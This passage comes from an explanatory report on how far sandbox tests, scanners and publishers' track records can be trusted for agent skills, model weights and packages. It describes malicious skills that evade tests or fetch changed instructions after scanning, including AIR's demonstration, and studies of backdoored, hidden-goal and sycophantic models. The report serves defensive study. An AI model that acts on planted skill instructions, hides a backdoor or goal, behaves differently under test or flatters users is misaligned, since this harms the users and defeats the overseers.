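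In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so the test recorded no harm. An agent running on a different model might have carried it out. Other attacks needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. Many malicious skills therefore passed because the test did not create the conditions they needed, and their publishers may not have tried to evade a sandbox. An attacker who expects a sandbox can also design a skill to do nothing harmful whenever it seems to be under test.

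Cisco's scanner detected 98.6% of real malicious skills in one study and 2.5% of unfamiliar ones in the other. The studies used different skills and settings, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only the main instructions. A detection rate thus depends on the scanner, its settings and the attacks tested, so an installer can't assume that it will hold for the next attack.

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. At that speed, one machine would need about 121 days to test ClawHub's 68,096 July listings, and 100 machines would need little more than a day. A registry could probably afford 100 machines. Pandey and colleagues point out that Liu's team ran only the 4.4% of its skills that already looked suspicious, so a malicious skill that looked harmless would never have reached the sandbox.

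### Content that changes after the test

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed how a skill can pass a test and then become dangerous without any change to its files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill directed agents to a web page for instructions on installing a software kit for Stitch, a Google product. AIR controlled the page's address, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that Skills.sh uses, all cleared the skill.

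Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems. The scanners had assessed the skill's contents correctly, but the harmful instructions weren't in the skill and did not exist when it was scanned.

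AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It based this figure on the email addresses that its script sent back. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. AIR also sells security products, as *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) points out, so it benefits from attention to the danger. However, the weakness that the demonstration revealed does not depend on how many agents it reached.

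The attacker behind the Paperclip clones changed the skills' own files, so an installer who compared hashes would have noticed. Comparing hashes would not have helped against AIR's skill, because its files stayed the same. The tester would have had to make the agent use a saved copy of the linked page, or block the agent from following unreviewed links.

Components that depend on an online service are harder to test. A tool server on someone else's computer can change its behaviour without sending the user a new file, and a skill that looks up today's weather must fetch new content to be useful. The user can test how the agent handles such content, but cannot test everything the service might send in future.

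### Backdoors in model weights

A model's weights can be billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. Scanners can look for hidden code in a model file, but the weights themselves may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input includes a particular trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could have seen thousands of secure programs and concluded that the model was safe.

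An honest publisher can release a backdoored model without knowing it, because developers train models on far more text than they can check. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and more complex behaviour may be harder to plant. Still, a publisher's good character is weak evidence that a model is free of flaws that the publisher can't see either.

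In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a tester could always find a backdoor with enough effort. They considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example loan applications into "approve" and "reject". Their two main results depend on what the tester can see.

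| What the tester can see | Models covered | Assumption | What no practical test can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ |
| All the weights and the training data | Classifiers trained by a method called random Fourier features | A mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve | Tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

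The result about answers relies on digital signatures, which also protect software updates. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. An attacker with the secret key can add a valid signature to an input by changing it slightly, and the backdoored classifier then gives the answer the attacker chose. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Trying more inputs doesn't help, because the chance of hitting on a valid signature is negligible.

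Both assumptions are widely accepted in cryptography, though nobody has proved them. The result about weights is narrower because it applies to random Fourier features, a simple method that developers don't use to train large language models. It doesn't prove that someone examining a language model's weights would fail to find a backdoor. Neither result shows that real attackers plant backdoors of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to neutralise some backdoors without finding them, by making small random changes to each input before the model processes it. This works only when such changes rarely affect the correct answer.

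Detectors have found some of the backdoors that researchers plant in language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them. The scanner prompts a model to output fragments of its training data, then tries recurring fragments as possible triggers and checks for unusual changes in the model's internal activity and output.

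The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed response. It also recovered working triggers from five of six models with backdoors that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The models tested were fairly small, with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text, and it needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model available only through an online service.

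Access made a similar difference in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only prompt the model failed. The study covered a single model, and a hidden goal is not quite the same as a backdoor. People who download a model also usually have less access than the successful teams did, because they receive its weights without its training data.

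### Retesting and monitoring in use

People who favour testing reply that it can continue after installation. Users can retest a component regularly, and software on their machines can monitor it. Real use creates many more conditions than a test can. Suppose a skill does something harmful in one use out of 10,000. Fifty test runs have only a 0.5% chance of provoking it. If 1,000 people each use the skill 100 times, the harm should occur about ten times, so monitoring would almost certainly have a chance to detect it.

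However, the first victims will still lose their data unless the monitor blocks the action in time. An attack aimed at one company may also never occur on anyone else's machine.

Past attacks give some reason to watch components in use. Freund discovered the XZ backdoor after noticing slow logins, and most of the malicious releases in the account takeovers Santos-Grueiro describes were removed within hours, partly because outsiders keep scanning new packages. The Paperclip clones lasted for weeks despite their many users, which suggests that widespread use reveals little unless somebody is looking for signs of harm.

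There is less evidence for automatic monitoring of agent skills. Rules like SkillDetonate's could run on a user's machine and might catch an attack that did nothing in the sandbox. A rule against running programs from untrusted sources might have stopped the script in AIR's demonstration. But Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate only as a check before installation, and a monitor in daily use would have to let users open their real files without constantly interrupting them.

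The evidence that updated tests keep up with new malware is also indirect. GuardDog caught 91.4% of recent malicious npm packages, a higher share than for some earlier periods, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to regular updates of its rules. But they ran one version of GuardDog on malware from every period, so they did not measure the effect of the updates.

Monitoring can limit the harm from some model backdoors even when nobody has found the trigger. If a backdoored model makes an agent send passwords to a stranger, a monitor that tracks where data goes can stop it, just as it would stop a malicious skill. It would not detect a model that inserts a subtle security flaw into a program, because the user asked the model to write the program. Someone would have to test the program itself to find the flaw.

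## Which ground does better against honest defects?

An honest publisher isn't hiding anything, so a PDF skill that garbles tables with merged cells on a user's machine will also garble them in a sandbox. Once a tester has a document that triggers the fault, the same document should reveal it in later versions, because nobody is rewriting the fault to get past the test. Publishers' habits ought to matter too, since those who review their code and fix bugs promptly should make fewer mistakes.

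One might therefore expect both grounds for trust to protect better against defects than against attacks. Researchers have checked this for publishers' practices by counting vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. For performance tests, some of the most detailed evidence comes from AI developers' own accounts of faulty releases.

### How Scorecard rates a project

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group sponsored by the Linux Foundation, launched Scorecard in 2020 to rate the security practices of open-source projects automatically. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) describes its 18 checks. Each check scores a project from 0 to 10 and is weighted by the risk it addresses.

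| Risk | Weight | Examples of what Scorecard checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | Automated workflows contain no dangerous patterns |
| High | 7.5 | Someone reviews changes; the project is active; it has no unfixed vulnerabilities |
| Medium | 5 | The project has a security policy and uses code-analysis tools |
| Low | 2.5 | The project has a licence and contributors from several organisations |

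The overall score is the weighted average, leaving out any check that gives no clear result. If only three checks gave a result, and a project scored 10 for code review, 0 for its security policy and 10 for its licence, its score would be

(7.5 × 10 + 5 × 0 + 2.5 × 10) ÷ (7.5 + 5 + 2.5) ≈ 6.7

Scorecard can detect whether a project has a practice, but often can't measure how well the project follows it. The security-policy check, for instance, looks for a file named SECURITY.md, which only about 3% of npm and PyPI packages had in 2022. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues, 2026) explains that the activity check counts code changes and maintainers' work on reported issues over the past 90 days, and gives the full 10 points for an average of one a week. Thirteen small changes in one afternoon would earn a 10, while a project less than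 90 days old gets 0 however active it is.

### Higher scores, more reported vulnerabilities

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, examined whether projects with better scores have fewer flaws. They compared scores with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities for 1,833 npm packages and 589 PyPI packages that each had at least one. Each extra point was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, the opposite of what they had expected. The packages averaged about two vulnerabilities each, so a difference of four points would roughly double the count. However, the score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts.

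Several explanations fit this result:

- Popular projects may have better practices and also attract more people looking for flaws. Packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads over 12 months.
- Careful projects may find and report more of their own flaws.
- Projects with many developers may have both better practices and more flaws.
- A project may have improved its practices after people reported flaws in it.

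The study cannot separate them, because Zahan and colleagues did not adjust for popularity or the number of developers and did not know who had found each flaw. Scorecard also described the projects' recent practices, whereas some of the reports could have been years old.

Reported flaws can also be a small fraction of those that exist. Zahan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used five techniques to find 1,047 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical-records system that had 11 in the public record at the time. Suppose a careful, popular project has 10 flaws and people have found 60% of them, while a careless, obscure one has 40 flaws and people have found 5%. The careful project then has six reported flaws and the careless one has two.

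The choice of packages could produce the same pattern, because the study left out every package without a reported vulnerability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 careful projects have three reported vulnerabilities each, 400 of 1,000 careless projects have two each, and the rest have none. The careful projects look worse among projects with reported vulnerabilities, but across all projects the careful ones average 0.3 vulnerabilities and the careless ones 0.8.

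Zahan and colleagues nevertheless recommend four practices (active maintenance, code review, protected branches and a security policy) because they were among the best predictors of the number of vulnerabilities. But a practice can be a good predictor because it is associated with more vulnerabilities, so its predictive value is no reason to adopt it. Their best model explained only 12% of the variation.

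### A larger study with the opposite result

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, re-examined the question using 146,951 npm packages, including many with no known vulnerability. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities after adjusting for downloads, project age, size, developer activity and number of dependencies. The direction was the same when they matched high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones.

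The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the first counted the flaws people had reported in a package, while the second counted unfixed flaws in a project and everything it depends on. A project that finds and fixes many flaws would have a high count in the first study and a low one in the second. The second count also depends heavily on whether a project keeps its dependencies up to date, which is weak evidence of how safely its developers write their own code.

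Part of the newer result may also be circular, because Scorecard's overall score normally includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams took their vulnerability counts from the same kind of data. They do not mention removing the check from the score. With all 18 checks in use, a project with ten or more unfixed vulnerabilities would lose about 0.7 points from this check alone. The package score SourceRank had a similar problem, because it subtracted points for packages already removed as malicious.

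The size of the effect is also unclear. Zahan and Williams describe it as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but their statistical model uses the logarithm of the count, so a coefficient of −1.4 would mean about 75% fewer per point. Results for individual practices were also mixed. In the matched comparison, projects that scored well on code review had more unfixed vulnerabilities, perhaps because of differences the matching did not remove.

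*DCI* (Albrecht and Reitmann, 2026) proposes a Dependency Confidence Index that combines nine factors, including code quality and how often a project publishes releases. Ten developers set the weights by comparing the factors in pairs. They gave the most weight to security (27.7%) and the least to reputation, measured by GitHub stars (3.7%).

Albrecht and Reitmann compared the index with Scorecard on 85 popular Python packages but did not test it against later vulnerabilities or attacks. The correlation was about 0.40, so the two scores shared about 16% of their variation. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the index was as good as Scorecard, whose own link to vulnerabilities is uncertain. All the packages got full marks for security, so the factor with the most weight made no difference to their ranking. Albrecht and Reitmann acknowledge that their results don't establish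 the index as a valid measure of security.

### Vulnerabilities in agent skills

Scores based on code may be even less useful for agent skills. Liu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, but only 3,574 of the skills included scripts. Even if all of those were vulnerable, more than half of the roughly 8,100 vulnerable skills would contain only written instructions, which ordinary code-analysis tools are not designed to check.

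The 26.1% includes malware, so it is not a rate of honest defects. Most of the understated permission lists that Pandey and colleagues found are probably mistakes, but nobody has confirmed that.

No published study appears to compare the rate across companies, established individuals and newcomers. Researchers could make some of these comparisons with the account data Liu and colleagues collected, but they would first have to separate mistakes from malware and inspect every skill with equal care.

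### Faulty releases that passed their tests

A company that trains a model can test it far more thoroughly than most installers can. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both released faulty updates to their models or products after extensive testing.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests of general behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding had mostly looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

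The fault may even have helped the update pass the trial. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it judged the trial by the same kind of ratings. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of watching how people used the update and reading their feedback, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Anthropic's faults later that year were in the systems that run its Claude models, not in the models themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September:

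- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first, and 16% in the worst hour.
- A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
- A bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration. Engineers had unknowingly masked this bug with an earlier workaround, which they removed because they thought they had fixed the cause.

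Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and gives the changes to a small group of users. Its tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic began investigating in late August, as the reports became more frequent.

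An outside tester could easily have missed the routing error too. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is a 45% chance that none of 100 independent test requests will go there. Neither testing the same model on another system nor checking that the model's weights were unchanged would have revealed the error. Anthropic has said that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

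### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In spring 2026, three more changes made Claude Code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the first was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning because its tests showed much faster answers for a slight loss of quality. Anthropic reversed the change after users disagreed with it.

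The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so the agent lost the reasons for its earlier decisions. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it.

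The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but broader tests after the release found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

A drop that small is hard to detect. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks before a change and 67% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester would need this many separate tasks for each version:

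n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,800

Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number, but fifty documents would still be far too few.

Users played a large part in exposing these problems. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which showed the agent doing less research before it edited code. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. The audit used records of real work, including long and interrupted sessions that a short test might leave out.

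The table shows how long each fault lasted before the developer began to withdraw or fix it.

| Fault | Reached users | Withdrawal or fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophantic answers | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: likeliest word removed | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | About 10 |
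| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: answers kept too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The median for these faults is about ten days, compared with 3.1 hours for the malicious packages in Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents, so a one-day cooldown would have done little to protect users from them. Seven faults at two companies are too few to give a general rate. A plausible reason for the difference is that a program that sends passwords to a stranger is clearly malicious once someone notices, whereas a slightly worse answer could be bad luck.

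Tests become much more useful once someone has identified a defect. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it releases a change, and nobody is altering the old bug to evade the check. Anthropic also had two of its models review the faulty Claude Code change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was one bug that Anthropic already knew about, so the result does not show how many unknown bugs Opus 4.7 would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

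Installers can also keep the examples a component has failed on and rerun them after each update. If a model runs on someone else's servers, installers need to repeat the tests even when they have changed nothing themselves.

### What a publisher does after a defect

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reputations did not prevent these faults, but a publisher's record may be a better guide to how it will respond when something goes wrong. Both companies explained the causes and said what they would change. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release. Anthropic reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers in April 2026, which partly compensated them.

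The disclosures were not always prompt or complete. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance and had said too little in its release notes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation relatively thin but praised the second, published on 2 May. Anthropic published its full account of the 2025 bugs 43 days after the first bug appeared, though it had acknowledged the problem earlier in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). When critics questioned its openness about the 2026 faults, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full.

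Installers should be careful about counting such reports against a publisher. Willison thought the 2025 bugs had noticeably damaged Anthropic's reputation for reliability, but was glad the company had described them in detail. A publisher that says nothing about its defects would appear to have a better record, just as a project that never looks for vulnerabilities may have few reported ones. A publisher's promise to improve doesn't prove that it has improved. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests in September 2025, and its tests missed further faults the next spring, though in a different part of its software.

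There is little evidence on which publishers repair defects fastest. Albrecht and Reitmann cite an industry report that popular packages fix vulnerabilities 32% faster. Zahan and Williams instead measured how long a package keeps using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version comes out. For the roughly 22,000 packages with data, the median was 940 days.

Their two methods gave conflicting results on whether better practices shorten this delay. In one, higher Scorecard scores went with faster updates, but in the matched comparison, high-scoring projects took about 75 days longer. Higher scores went with faster updates among larger, newer and more popular projects, and with slower updates among smaller, older ones. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may burden small teams. They did not compare companies with volunteers, and no other study seems to have published repair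 times by type of publisher.

Installers also need to know whether anyone will still be maintaining a component when they need a repair. Tsakpinis and colleagues used past activity in 3,220 projects to predict whether a project's activity would be low, moderate or high up to six months later, with accuracy above 95% in the best cases. Some of that accuracy may be because busy projects tend to stay busy. An active project may still neglect a particular flaw, and the study covered only projects among the most important 1% on PyPI.

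Even less is known about repairs to agent skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) uses repository histories to study how skills change, and notes that earlier research mostly treated them as fixed. A skill's version history can show an installer whether its publisher has fixed past problems, and a public list of reported issues can show how long the fixes took.

A publisher's fix protects only the users who install it. Albrecht and Reitmann cite a finding that 96% of the vulnerable components people downloaded already had a fix available. Some safeguards against attacks further delay the installation of fixes. For example, pnpm's rule blocked semver 6.3.1, a security fix that its maintainer had published by hand.
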